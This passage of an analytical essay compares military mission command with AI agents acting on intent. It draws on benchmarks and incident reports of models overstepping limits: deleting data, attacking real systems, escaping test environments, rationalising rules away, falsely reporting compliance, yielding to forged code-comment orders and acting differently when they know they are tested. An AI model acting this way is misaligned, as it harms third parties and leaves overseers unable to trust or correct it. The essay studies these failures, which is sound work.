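| 20 models writing planning briefs | The brief met a requirement on the planners' list | 62% for the best model; 33% on inferred judgments across models | Military planners |
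| 16 models doing phone tasks | The agent met every unstated requirement of a request | 48% for the best model | The researchers and expert reviewers |
| 9 models assisting simulated users | The agent inferred an unstated wish or asked about it | 67% for the best model | Experts who wrote the tasks |
| 5 models doing computer tasks with the goal missing | The agent finished the intended task and kept its rules | 12.5% on average | The original instructions |

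Company commanders matched their commander's intent 34 percent of the time on the strict count, and models met 33 percent of the requirements that called for inference. The two figures are close by coincidence, since the first is a share of whole decisions and the second is a share of checklist items. A brief could miss half the checklist and still lead to the right decision, or meet nearly all of it and lead to the wrong one because it missed a single essential item.

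The tests also deliberately differ in difficulty. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept a scenario only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed. Their 48 percent is therefore useful for comparing models but gives almost no indication of how often a model would misread an ordinary request. Shattuck's situation reports were hard for a different reason, because they described moments when plans break down.

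Officers might do badly on the machines' tests too, but hardly anyone has checked. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues say their benchmark has no human baseline, partly because a planning team needs a week or more to write one brief. Their planners graded some of the models' work, and on 26 of 190 items they split two against two over whether the brief had met the requirement. If experts disagree that often about a written requirement, even a very good staff might score well below 100 percent.

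The officers had spent a week working on their own orders, had years of training in the same doctrine, and knew their battalion commander personally, at least slightly. The models had none of these advantages, but a model can reread every page of an order in seconds and will not forget the statement of intent through fatigue. The officers also served in the 1990s, while the models in these studies go out of date in months.

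The evidence does not show whether machines misread intent more often than officers do, but it weakens a common argument on each side. Anyone who rejects AI agents because they cannot infer a commander's intent has to explain why officers are acceptable when they infer it correctly perhaps half the time. Supporters of commanding AI agents as subordinates cannot cite the models' fluency as evidence for their view, because the models do worst when an order leaves the most to inference.

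### A test that would settle it

The obvious experiment is to repeat Shattuck's with AI agents added, which nobody appears to have done. Battalion commanders would write real orders from a brigade order. Company commanders and AI agents would receive the same orders and maps, and each would write a plan and brief it back, asking questions if needed. Somebody outside the battalion would then write situation reports, and the officers and agents would have to respond without further contact with the battalion commanders, as they would under jamming.

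The battalion commanders would have to record their answers before seeing anyone else's. They should also list which other decisions they would accept and which they would not, with reasons, so that a good but unexpected plan does not count as a failure. Afterwards, they would judge the responses without knowing which came from people. An editor could put all the responses in the same format, since a model's prose might reveal which ones it wrote. Independent officers could check the judgments, and they should compare the reasons as well as the decisions, to catch decisions that matched only by luck.

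The company commanders did not know what the test was for, and the agents should not know either. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) found that all 20 models it examined became less willing to start a war when told they were taking an alignment test. An agent that knows somebody is studying intent might quote the commander's paragraph in every answer, as Shattuck's successful officers did, and look more faithful than it would be in the field.

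The results would be more useful if at least one situation report left the original order as the right course, to catch agents that improvise whenever something changes. Another report should give the subordinate a view that contradicts the commander's map, as happened to Lucan. Some agents should receive the commander's earlier orders and others should not, to show whether knowing them helps. At least one agent should be a model small enough to run on a drone.

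Each agent should answer every report several times to show how consistently it succeeds, because a commander gets only one try. In AM-Bench, DeepSeek's V4 Flash succeeded at least once in three tries on 40 percent of the incomplete tasks, but in all three tries on only 11 percent.

The experiment would need about 150 episodes each for officers and machines to reliably detect a difference if officers matched their commander 34 percent of the time and machines did so 50 percent of the time. Each group would be nearly five times the size of Shattuck's. The real number would be higher, because this estimate assumes that episodes are independent, and officers in the same battalion share a commander.

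The cost of collecting this data need not be prohibitive. Shattuck recommended his method to battalions as cheap training that requires three to five situation reports, a video camera and the executive officer as moderator. Units that adopted it would produce the human half of the data during their normal work, and running the agents on the same orders would add little to the cost.

Commanders would still need more than the match rate to choose between an officer and a machine. They would have to judge how much harm each mismatch would have done, because a drone that waits too long and one that reveals the trucks have both misread the order, but the harm may differ. They would also need to know whether different officers or drones would make the same error. Shattuck's company commanders made different mistakes, from poor tactics to excessive caution, while drones running the same model might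 all make the same mistake.

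## Whether acting on intent leads machines to exceed their authority

An agent can read its commander's intent correctly and still do something the commander forbade. If the armed drone at the river fired against orders, headquarters would see the same burning tank whether the drone had misunderstood its orders or had understood them and fired anyway to give the trucks more time. Clearer orders might have prevented the misunderstanding, but they probably wouldn't have stopped a drone that understood its orders and overreached.

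Mission command makes overreach harder to define because it calls for some disobedience. Subordinates have to work out which parts of an order describe a method, which they may change, and which parts set a limit. Sympathetic examples can make the two harder to tell apart. In Hepworth and colleagues' paper, for instance, a fictional ambulance exceeds its detour limit.

### Sharon at the Mitla Pass

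On 29 October 1956 Israel invaded the Sinai and dropped a paratroop battalion near the eastern end of the Mitla Pass, on a road to the Suez Canal. Ariel Sharon drove the rest of his brigade across the desert to join it. His men were on open ground and he feared an attack by Egyptian armour, so he wanted to move into the pass. Headquarters refused, but on 31 October it let him send a patrol, provided the patrol avoided a serious fight.

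Sharon sent a combat force in half-tracks, with tanks in support. Egyptian soldiers hidden in caves above the road opened fire, and the paratroopers fought into the night to clear them out. The battle killed 38 Israelis, wounded about 120 and killed more than 200 Egyptians. The brigade then gave up the pass, which it did not need for its next task.

Moshe Dayan, the chief of staff, later published a diary of the campaign in which he complained mainly that the paratroopers had called the operation a patrol to satisfy the general staff. He criticized the attack itself less harshly, because he preferred officers who did more than he asked to officers who did less. Sharon's promotion stalled for several years, but he later commanded a division and became prime minister.

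### François in East Prussia

In August 1914 Maximilian von Prittwitz, who commanded the German Eighth Army, wanted to meet the invading Russians near Gumbinnen. Hermann von François, one of his corps commanders, advanced about 25 kilometres further and attacked them at Stallupönen on the 17th. When Prittwitz ordered him to break off, François reportedly replied that he would once he had beaten the Russians. He lost about 1,500 men, inflicted nearly five times as many losses, and then withdrew.

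Three days later the Germans attacked at Gumbinnen, as François had urged. The hasty attack failed, and the Germans lost more than 14,000 men. Prittwitz panicked and was then relieved of command.

His successors, Paul von Hindenburg and Erich Ludendorff, set out to destroy a second Russian army near Tannenberg. François first delayed his attack because his artillery had not arrived. Then, on 28 August, he ignored Ludendorff's order to turn north and pushed east, cutting off the Russians' retreat. The Russian army lost at least 70,000 men, and its commander killed himself.

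François's march east looks like the initiative that mission command is supposed to produce, because Ludendorff wanted to trap the Russians and François found a better way to do it. Stallupönen is a better example of overreach, because Prittwitz wanted the corps intact for a later battle and François risked it against a force almost three times as large after receiving an explicit order to stop.

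François won praise for Tannenberg, and in October the Kaiser gave him command of the Eighth Army. He lost it within weeks, after Hindenburg and Ludendorff asked him for his old corps and he sent them a worse one.

### Judging initiative by its results

Sharon and François both trusted their own view of the ground over their commander's, and their reputations depended heavily on what the enemy did next. If the Russians had surrounded François at Stallupönen, historians might remember him as the general who nearly lost East Prussia in the first week, even though his decision would have been the same.

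Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out rather than by what the person could have known at the time. In an army, it affects who gets promoted. Suppose 100 officers each exceed their orders in a gamble with even odds, and the army promotes the 50 who win and dismisses the 50 who lose. The officers who remain have all learned that exceeding orders works, and they will judge the next generation.

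Dayan's reaction suggests that armies sometimes forgive overreach even when it fails. This fits the American field regulations of 1941, which treated inaction as worse than an error of judgment. But two famous cases cannot show how often officers exceed their authority, because historians write little about officers who ask to enter a pass, are refused and stay where they are.

### Agents that took unauthorised steps

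In an early AI case from July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. By his account, he had repeatedly told it to change nothing without his permission, and it deleted his live database anyway. It then wrongly told him that he could not recover the data. The agent said it had "panicked", but models often give plausible explanations of their behaviour that have little to do with its cause. The agent clearly broke a limit, but this may not count as overreach, because deleting the database did nothing for Lemkin's project.

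More recent cases have a clearer connection to the task. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) collects several from AI companies' own reports. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes went "beyond the user's authorization to keep a task running". One user asked it only to keep a job alive, and it copied access credentials to another machine to restart the job. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 in rare cases tried to get around restrictions to achieve some version of the user's goal, and the Chinese company Moonshot described "excessive proactiveness" in Kimi K3.

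These reports show that overreach happens in real use, but not how often. Benchmarks measure its frequency, and their results vary widely. *SNARE* (2026) gave coding agents harmless requests and found that they also did something unauthorised in 4.8 to 57.2 percent of cases, depending on the combination of agent software and model.

Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing overreach in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*. They told agents the rules and then set a target that was hard to meet honestly. In one of 40 scenarios, an agent had to invite 50 eligible patients to join a clinical trial, but the database held only 30, plus 25 whose test results were slightly too high to qualify. One model treated the 25 results as probable typing errors and overwrote them all.

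Across 12 models, the share of runs with a serious violation ranged from 0 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8 percent for Grok 4.20, and was at least 25 percent for most models. When Li and colleagues later showed the models a record of their actions, some rated those actions as unethical. Ignorance of the rules is therefore a poor explanation for the violations, although a violation is easier to recognise in hindsight than in the middle of a task.

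### The Claude incidents

The best-documented cases are the Anthropic evaluations that Nichols cites, in which models were told they had no internet access when they did. Each model had to break into a fictional organisation's computers and find a hidden piece of information, and some models attacked real organisations.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) called these events closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had apparently believed that the real systems were part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and largely withdrew that explanation. It now blamed recklessness and biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue. It also said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's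 statements.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. It read users' data and deleted records, knowing the company was real. When Anthropic replayed the episode and asked the model whether it had authorisation, it answered yes 75 percent of the time, but when asked who had given it, the model always admitted that it had none. In other replays, the model acted against the company in about 69 percent of runs, but in only 23 percent after it saw a notice prohibiting access, and in none after the operator told it that access was forbidden. This looks more like a misreading of its authority than overreach, but the misreading was careless, because the model almost never raised the question of authorisation unprompted.

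Claude Mythos 5's actions are harder to excuse. It published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, and used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Early on, it wrote that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then persuaded itself that the internet was a simulation. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence separately, the copies classed 79 percent of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had reached that conclusion about 1 percent of the time.

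Stronger hints that the systems were real made Mythos 5 more likely to say so, but did not significantly change its actions. Only an unambiguous statement that they were real stopped it from publishing the software by its original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated route in 22 percent of replays.

Mythos 5 and Sharon each described their actions as within the limit rather than openly defying it. Sharon had permission for a patrol and called his force a patrol, while the model accepted that attacking real systems was wrong but called the systems simulated. An agent that reasons this way can sincerely report that it respects every limit, so asking it will not reveal much.

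The other two models were more inclined to stop. An internal research model broke into one outside system and withdrew after it recognised a real company, but it withdrew in only 5.5 percent of replays from that point. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to quit its task when the target became unreachable, but the quit command did not work. It tried to quit seven more times during a run in which it also broke into someone else's machine.

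None of the instructions said which systems were in scope, so these incidents fall between misreading and overreach. They are also rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe, though most of those transcripts probably gave the models no opportunity to do anything similar. The company was investigating itself, but has agreed to let METR conduct an independent review.

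The false statement about internet access cannot explain everything that happened last summer. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that models took 19 actions to try to hack third parties during British government safety tests. In the case involving Mythos 5, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

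### Whether officers and models overreach for the same reasons

Career incentives can encourage an officer to exceed his orders. Let p be the chance that exceeding an order works, G the benefit to his career if it does, and L the harm to his career if it fails. Neither G nor L counts the soldiers who might die. If obeying leaves his career unchanged, exceeding the order helps his career on average when p is greater than L/(G + L). An army that forgives failure makes L small. If L is a third of G, any chance of success above one in four is enough.

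Overconfidence makes this worse, because an officer who overestimates p will gamble sooner. He may also be wrong about the purpose he thinks he is serving. In Shattuck's study, company commanders matched their commander's intent only about a third to a half of the time.

Training can give a model a similar incentive, even though it has "no career to end", as Nichols puts it. Suppose the model scores 1 for finishing a task and 0 for stopping when a limit blocks the task. Crossing the limit then scores 1 unless the grader notices and deducts points. If the grader catches one violation in ten, the deduction must be more than ten times the reward before stopping scores better on average.

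Training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well, and that behaviour can persist when it is no longer scored, even if the model does not aim for a high score. This is outcome bias again, but in an automated grader, which may repeat the mistake many thousands of times.

Experimental evidence supports this explanation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes training a model on 80 tasks that earlier models had cheated on or could have cheated on. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, the model trained this way carried out the attack in 38 percent of runs. None of eight production models did. This shows that rewarding cheating can produce overreach, but not that it caused the real incidents. Anthropic found no single root cause for the biased reasoning in Mythos 5.

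A training decision probably contributed. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first was trained partly on tasks with a legitimate obstacle, where it earned a reward only if it accepted failure and didn't try to get around the obstacle. The second was trained without these tasks and was also penalised for asking unnecessary questions. Staff found the second version much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now considers removing the tasks a mistake.

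The staff who chose the more usable model acted much as Dayan did when he said he preferred officers who overdid things. Customers and commanders notice when a subordinate stops to ask unnecessarily, but rarely when stopping prevented a disaster. The pressure towards overreach is therefore likely to return even after a company has fixed its training tasks.

Still, the two causes differ in ways that affect the remedy. An officer who exceeds his orders can foresee a court martial, and he may fear for his men. Trying to deter a model with punishment makes little sense, but a company can retrain it and replace every copy, which an army cannot do with its officers.

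### Whether explicit limits and newer training help

Supporters of commanding AI agents can reply that many of these agents had vague limits, or were trained with methods that companies have since improved. The evidence for explicit limits is fairly strong. Lim and Neo took 100 real coding sessions, stopped each one partway through and had another model play the user from there. In one scenario, the agent had to edit a file and found it locked. Three recent models got around the lock in 87 to 94 of the 100 sessions.

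An agent might reasonably interpret a locked file as a fault, so Lim and Neo repeated the test with a written rule against editing or unlocking such files. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro then stopped doing so completely. Kimi K3 still broke the rule in 13 sessions. In one of them, it wrote that the rule was "a hard constraint" and then looked for a way around it. Most of the apparent overreach in the first test was therefore probably misreading, but these 13 cases are better evidence of overreach.

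*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) found a similar effect with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code took unauthorised actions in 17.1 percent of scenarios when the instructions left out what the user had consented to, and in none of the same scenarios when the instructions included it.

The wording of a limit also matters. Anthropic now tells its testing partners to write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". An agent that finds a working connection learns that the second sentence is false, but not whether it may use the connection. A brigade commander could make the same mistake by telling a drone only which troops are at a ford when he means that it must not fire there.

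However, a model can become less likely to obey a limit as a task goes on. In replays of the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic inserted a reminder to leave alone any system the task had not named. The model stopped immediately 90 percent of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, 55 percent after one further step of its own work, and 40 percent after three. A jammed drone may take hundreds of steps after its last order. Its software could repeat the limits before every action without a radio link, but nobody seems to have tested whether repetition keeps working for hours.

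Strong pressure towards the task can also outweigh a clear rule, as it did in the Aithos Foundation's simulated businesses.

Evidence suggests that newer training makes models less likely to exceed their authority but does not always stop them. Anthropic built a simulated version of its security test in which the only solution lay outside the stated scope. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Opus 5 and 33 percent for Mythos 5.1. In tasks that a model could not finish without probing or breaking out of its test environment, Mythos 5 tried to get out 59 percent of the time, Opus 5 15 percent and Mythos 5.1 never.

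The newest models look better when compared with Mythos 5 because Mythos 5 was unusually bad. In the security test, the older Opus 4.7 took severely harmful actions in 22 percent of runs, fewer than either of the newest models. Li and colleagues also compared models with their predecessors and found that violations had risen in four product families and fallen in five. The problem continued after the summer's incidents. In October, Anthropic said that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around websites' restrictions (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). The company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

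In the security test, the newest Claude models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were right, so the test may overstate how often they would act harmfully in reality. This is less reassuring for an army, which runs exercises all the time and tries to make them realistic, so a drone that has lost contact might have decent grounds for thinking a real mission was an exercise.

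Good results on one test may not carry over to another either. Claude Opus 4.7 had no violations in 80 runs of Li and colleagues' benchmark, yet it was the model that deleted a real company's records in the security test. The benchmark stated the rules and the security test did not, which probably explains some of the difference. An army would have to assume that its own orders will sometimes leave rules unstated too.

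### When a rule blocks the task and nobody is there to ask

The decisive measurement would be how often an agent that cannot ask anyone crosses a limit that blocks its purpose. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) came close to measuring this. It uses seven imaginary organisations, including a hospital system and a payments company, with staff directories, internal documents and chat. In each of 97 scenarios, a user hands over a routine job and leaves. The agent then finds that finishing the job would break a rule, for example because a payment needs two signatures and has only one. Everybody who could approve an exception is away, so the agent can either stop slightly short of the goal or break the rule.

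Lee and colleagues tested 12 open models with and without pressure to continue. In the runs with pressure, agents had instructions to see the job through and received up to six automatic messages telling them to keep going. When the rule was in an internal document, agents broke it in 32.2 percent of runs without pressure and 43.6 percent with it. When the user stated the same rule in the request, the figures were 4.7 and 8.5 percent.

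Most of this was overreach rather than misreading. Under pressure, 98.3 percent of the violations of document rules came after the agent had been shown the rule. In 87 of a sample of 98 such violations, the agent had written the rule down in its own reasoning. Agents usually justified the violations by citing the user's goal. They often used an emergency procedure that the documents reserved for other situations, much as an officer might call an attack a patrol.

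The same rule was about five times as likely to fail when it came from the organisation's files as when it came from the person assigning the work. This should worry anyone who plans to govern a machine with a very long document. Commanders could partly address the problem by repeating the most important limits in the order itself, but a limit repeated alongside hundreds of others may lose the advantage of being there.

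The agents' reports did not reliably disclose violations. Of 178 violations that occurred only under pressure, the final report falsely claimed compliance in 60 and disclosed the violation in 67. In most of the rest, the agent described its actions without mentioning that they broke a rule. Dayan's complaint about the patrol applies here too, since a commander who gets a false account cannot correct the subordinate or judge how much to delegate next time.

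Violation rates differed greatly between models. Under pressure, GLM 5.3 broke document rules in 1 percent of runs and gpt-oss-120b in 89.7 percent. A low rate is good only if the agent also does its job, and one of the smaller models avoided some violations by barely attempting the work. Lee and colleagues guarded against this by including versions of each task in which the action was allowed.

The benchmark leaves out several things an army would need to know. It did not test the leading proprietary models, and it made models persistent by instructing them to be, whereas some models become persistent through training. In the benchmark, obeying the rule only left a job slightly unfinished. At the river, obeying might mean that the brigade loses its trucks, and those higher stakes could make an agent more likely to break the rule or make it more careful.

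Nobody appears to have given officers an equivalent test, so there is no human rate to compare with the 43.6 percent. Rerunning Shattuck's exercise with both officers and AI agents could supply one, if some of the situation reports described cases where a stated limit stood in the way of the commander's purpose. Other reports should permit the tempting action, to identify subordinates who stay within the limit only because they fail to act.

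Before learning how each action turned out, the judges should decide whether the subordinate acted properly. The exercise could also measure outcome bias by telling some judges that a forbidden attack saved the brigade and others that it killed 38 soldiers, then comparing their verdicts on the same decision.

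## Whether initiative drifts from its purpose over a long mission

A subordinate who understood the order and kept within its limits on the first day can still be doing the wrong thing on the tenth. Either his aim has shifted, perhaps to one part of the task or an easier substitute for it, or the commander's purpose has changed and nobody could tell him. Admiral William Halsey is a famous example of a shifted aim, and Lieutenant Hiroo Onoda of an outdated purpose. A remedy for one kind of drift can make the other worse, since Halsey needed someone to hold him to his task and Onoda needed someone to release him from his.

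### Halsey at Leyte Gulf

In October 1944 Halsey's Third Fleet was covering the American landing on Leyte, in the central Philippines. His orders told him to protect the landing, but they also said that if he got or could create an "opportunity for destruction of major portion of the enemy fleet", "such destruction becomes the primary task". According to the history site Weapons and Warfare, Halsey's superior, Admiral Chester Nimitz, inserted this clause to avoid giving him vague orders like those Raymond Spruance had worked under that June. Spruance had kept his fleet close to the landing on Saipan, and most of the Japanese carriers had escaped.

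On 24 October Halsey's aircraft attacked a force of Japanese battleships and cruisers under Takeo Kurita, which was heading for San Bernardino Strait, the northern route to the landing beaches. Kurita turned back. That afternoon American scouts found Japanese carriers far to the north. The carriers were bait, with only about a hundred aircraft between them. Halsey took his whole force after them, leaving the strait unguarded. Kurita turned round again, came through in the dark and at dawn met a group of small escort carriers and destroyers off the island of Samar. The Americans lost five ships and more than 1,000 men that day. Kurita then withdrew, apparently thinking he had run into the main American fleet.

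Destroying the enemy fleet was a proxy for keeping the landing safe. It had been a good proxy for most of the war, because carriers were Japan's most dangerous ships. But by late 1944 Japan had lost most of its trained carrier pilots, and Kurita's battleships were the greater threat to the beaches. Nimitz's clause did not cover what the landing force would need while Halsey was away pursuing the carriers.

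Halsey defended himself for years. In a naval magazine article published seven years after the war and quoted by Weapons and Warfare, he explained that he had considered leaving his battleships, as Task Force 34, to guard the strait while his carriers went north. He rejected this because Japanese aircraft might have done more damage to a divided fleet than to a whole one. He also believed, from his pilots' reports, that they had crippled Kurita's force. In his autobiography, quoted in Citizendium's *Battle of Leyte Gulf*, he blamed divided command. He answered to Nimitz, while Thomas Kinkaid, whose ships protected the beaches, answered to General Douglas MacArthur. *Tarnished Victory*, a thesis on the battle, also attributes differing objectives and unnecessary deaths to this split. According to Weapons and Warfare, Halsey's report after the battle pointed to the failure of the Japanese plan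 and the defeat of their fleet.

Halsey's written orders are a much better defence of his decision than the outcome, since the escort carriers survived as well as they did partly because Kurita gave up. Halsey could reasonably claim that he was following Nimitz's instructions, although Kurita had most of the heavy ships, so the carriers to the north were arguably not the "major portion" of the Japanese fleet. If Halsey's claim is right, the orders had already changed the aim before anyone sailed. A machine with the same clause might well go north too, and its records would show that it had followed its orders at every step. A commander who makes one key task "primary" should therefore also state the minimum that the other tasks still require, such as keeping a few ships at the strait.

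### Onoda on Lubang

Onoda, a Japanese intelligence officer, arrived on the Philippine island of Lubang in December 1944 with orders to wreck its airstrip and pier. His superiors forbade him to surrender or kill himself. According to Mike Dash History's *Final straggler* (2015), they told him that it might take three years or five, but "whatever happens, we’ll come back for you". He was to keep leading as long as he had one soldier left. The orders gave no date or event that would end them.

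American troops captured the island a few months later, and Onoda took three men into the hills. He carried on a guerrilla war until March 1974, by which time he was alone. According to Mike Dash History, the war killed 30 islanders and wounded 100.

Japan tried repeatedly to call Onoda back. In 1945 aircraft dropped leaflets with a genuine surrender order from General Tomoyuki Yamashita, Onoda's army commander. Onoda, who had trained in propaganda, declared the leaflet a forgery full of errors, according to History Hit's *Hiroo Onoda*. He later said he had believed the search parties were the work of a puppet government the Americans had installed in Tokyo, the Taipei Times (2014) reported. He also dismissed the newspapers that searchers left for him as propaganda. When American aircraft flew over during the Vietnam War, he took them as proof that his own war was still going on. In his memoir,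 as the Philippine newspaper article *Hiroo Onoda* (2014) recounts, he described persuading his companions as well as himself. He gave up only when Yoshimi Taniguchi, the officer who had given him his final instructions and was by then a bookseller, flew to the island and relieved him of duty in person.

Shin Tsuda, who ghostwrote the memoir, disputed this story in 1976, saying Onoda had known the war was over. Beatrice Trefalt, a scholar of Japan, points out that he had newspapers and a radio. If they are right, Onoda was using his orders as an excuse, and he is a poor example of an honest subordinate whom the news never reached. But an honest subordinate, or a machine, could still reason the way Onoda said he did.

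### Why a machine that resists false orders is hard to recall

An enemy who can jam a drone's radio may also be able to send it messages, and a recall order is an obvious one to forge. Designers therefore have good reason to require strong evidence before the drone accepts a recall, but this also makes it more likely to ignore a real one.

Suppose the enemy sends nine false recalls for every genuine one, and the drone judges each by its plausibility. A lenient check might accept 90 percent of the genuine recalls and 30 percent of the false ones, in which case three quarters of the recalls the drone obeyed would be false. A stricter check might accept only 1 percent of the false recalls but reject 80 percent of the genuine ones. These figures are invented, but any check that relies on plausibility involves some such trade-off. The trade-off is worst when the news is surprising, as Japan's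 surrender was to Onoda.

Cryptography removes much of the problem. A digital signature lets the drone check who sent a message without judging whether the message is believable, and an enemy without the commander's secret key cannot produce a valid signature. Onoda in effect accepted only one signature, Taniguchi's. If Taniguchi had died in the war, perhaps nobody could have recalled Onoda. An army could give recall keys to several officers, though each additional key is another one for the enemy to steal.

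Signing a recall order doesn't help if jamming blocks it. A language model might also receive a valid recall and find reasons to disregard it, much as Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that the real internet was a simulation. It would be safer for ordinary software outside the model to check the signature and revoke the drone's authority directly.

### Drift in experiments on AI agents

Researchers have mostly tested whether an AI's aim shifts. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a fund in a simulated stock market. Each model's goal was either to maximise profit or to minimise the emissions of the companies it invested in. For 30 trading quarters, the models received news articles and emails in favour of the opposite goal, but no orders to change. Once a model started to drift, it also received articles praising its new strategy.

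The drift score measured how much less of its budget a model invested in line with its goal under this pressure than without it. A model that went from 80 percent to 60 percent scored 0.2. With a plain statement of the goal, scores ran from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal. Telling the models that this was their "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly in every case.

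A second test was closer to Halsey's situation. The models first had to pursue profit as a means to an end, then return to cutting emissions once the fund reached a certain size. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought no unsuitable shares after the switch, even when the profit phase had lasted 64 quarters and filled more than 90,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. The models were generally worse at selling shares they already held than at choosing new ones.

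The length of the run was probably not the main cause of the drift, because most of it disappeared when Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with meaningless filler of the same length. They suspect that models copy the pattern of their own earlier actions, though most of their evidence for this was not statistically significant. If they are right, a drone that has looked for tanks all night may have trouble switching to another task, even if it still has a clear record of why it was looking.

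Those models date from 2024. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the pressure test with newer ones, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found almost no drift over 30 steps. But some of the same models drifted when they took over a portfolio from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued in the wrong direction, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently recovered. An army would face this problem whenever a new drone replaced a damaged one and read its log. In a second simulation, of a hospital emergency room, most models recovered much better, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the task.

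Menon and colleagues also had models seek profit for 15 quarters, then rewrote their standing instructions to demand lower emissions, without sending a message about the change. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently carried on seeking profit. The GPT and Gemini models changed course at once, as did the version of Claude that reasons before it answers. The new order was genuine and in plain view, so the models that missed it did worse in one respect than Onoda, who had read the leaflets.

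The opposite mistake is to accept a change of purpose from someone with no authority to make it. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents 12 tasks in a row and a rule to follow throughout. The code contained comments urging the agents to break the rule. In one setting, where the rule favoured speed over an extra security check and the comments favoured security, GPT-5 mini was breaking the rule in every run by the ninth task. The agents resisted the comments much better when the rule favoured security or privacy, although Grok Code Fast 1 gave way when it favoured privacy.

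Saebo and colleagues treat this as drift towards values the models already hold. That is probably part of the explanation, but some of the comments looked like new orders. One claimed to be a mandatory compliance notice, effective immediately. An employee who obeyed it might be doing the right thing, or might have fallen for a forgery. GPT-5 mini changed course promptly when Menon and colleagues gave it a genuine new order, but in Saebo and colleagues' experiment it also gave way to comments that carried no authority. One model in two different experiments proves little, but a drone with both habits would readily obey a recall order from its commanders or one forged by the enemy.

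### Longer runs and lost instructions

The newest evidence is more encouraging. In *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026), AI agents built browser games from scratch, each of which took hours and around 1,000 model calls. Another model sampled actions from each run and judged whether they still served the task. It judged that 96 to 100 percent did for GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3. On the largest games, GPT-6.1 Sol followed its original plan less closely towards the end (91 percent of sampled actions, down from 100), but every sampled action still served the goal. Nearly all of the unplanned work was useful, which is roughly what a commander wants from a subordinate under mission command.

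Nobody was pushing these agents off task, however, and the purpose of the game never changed. An agent can also score well for staying on task without serving its purpose. A reviewer who checked Halsey's actions against his orders would probably have marked the run north as on task. Kimi K3 stayed on task almost as well as the others, but players seldom preferred its games.

*The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes much worse failures in an older simulation, in which models ran an imaginary vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Every model had some runs in which it fell into a "meltdown" and rarely recovered. These breakdowns had no clear connection with the model's context window, the text it can consider at once, filling up. The results come from 2025, and newer models may well do better, but an average over many runs can hide a single serious failure, such as a brigade losing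 its trucks.

Agents that run for a long time have to summarise their history because the full record no longer fits in their context window. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested how this affects standing rules, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. Seven models never broke the rules while they could see the full text, but broke them 30 percent of the time after a single summary. They broke a rule in 38 percent of the cases where the summary had dropped it, and in none where the summary had kept it.

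The summaries kept the current task but left out the background. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for rules specific to one organisation, compared with 6 for rules against things that models tend to refuse anyway, such as stealing secret keys. A commander's wish to keep the enemy from noticing the drone is much more like an organisation-specific rule. The violation rate also depended more on which model wrote the summary than on which model acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke organisation-specific rules 7 percent of the time when it worked from its own summaries and 53 percent when it worked from DeepSeek's.

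A long mission would involve many summaries. With a generous limit of 300 words, 88 percent of rules survived a single summary. If each later summary had the same independent chance of keeping a rule, only about 28 percent would survive ten (0.88 to the tenth power). A rule that has survived several summaries may be more likely to survive the next, because earlier summaries provide an example to copy, but Chen did not test a long series.

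### When a purpose passes through several agents

At Leyte, several admirals knew that the strait mattered, but each had some reason to think that someone else was watching it. On the afternoon of 24 October, Halsey sent his commanders a message headed "Battle Plan" about a new task force. Nimitz read it with approval, according to Weapons and Warfare. Halsey meant that he would form Task Force 34 if he gave a further order, but Nimitz and Kinkaid both thought that the force already existed and was guarding the strait. Kinkaid didn't ask Halsey about it until the early hours of the next morning. By the time Halsey answered that the task force was with him in the north, Kurita was already firing.

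Teams of AI agents can fail in a similar way. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) asked Claude models to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to decide which goal to favour. In some runs one agent did the whole job, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight coders, who could not talk to one another.

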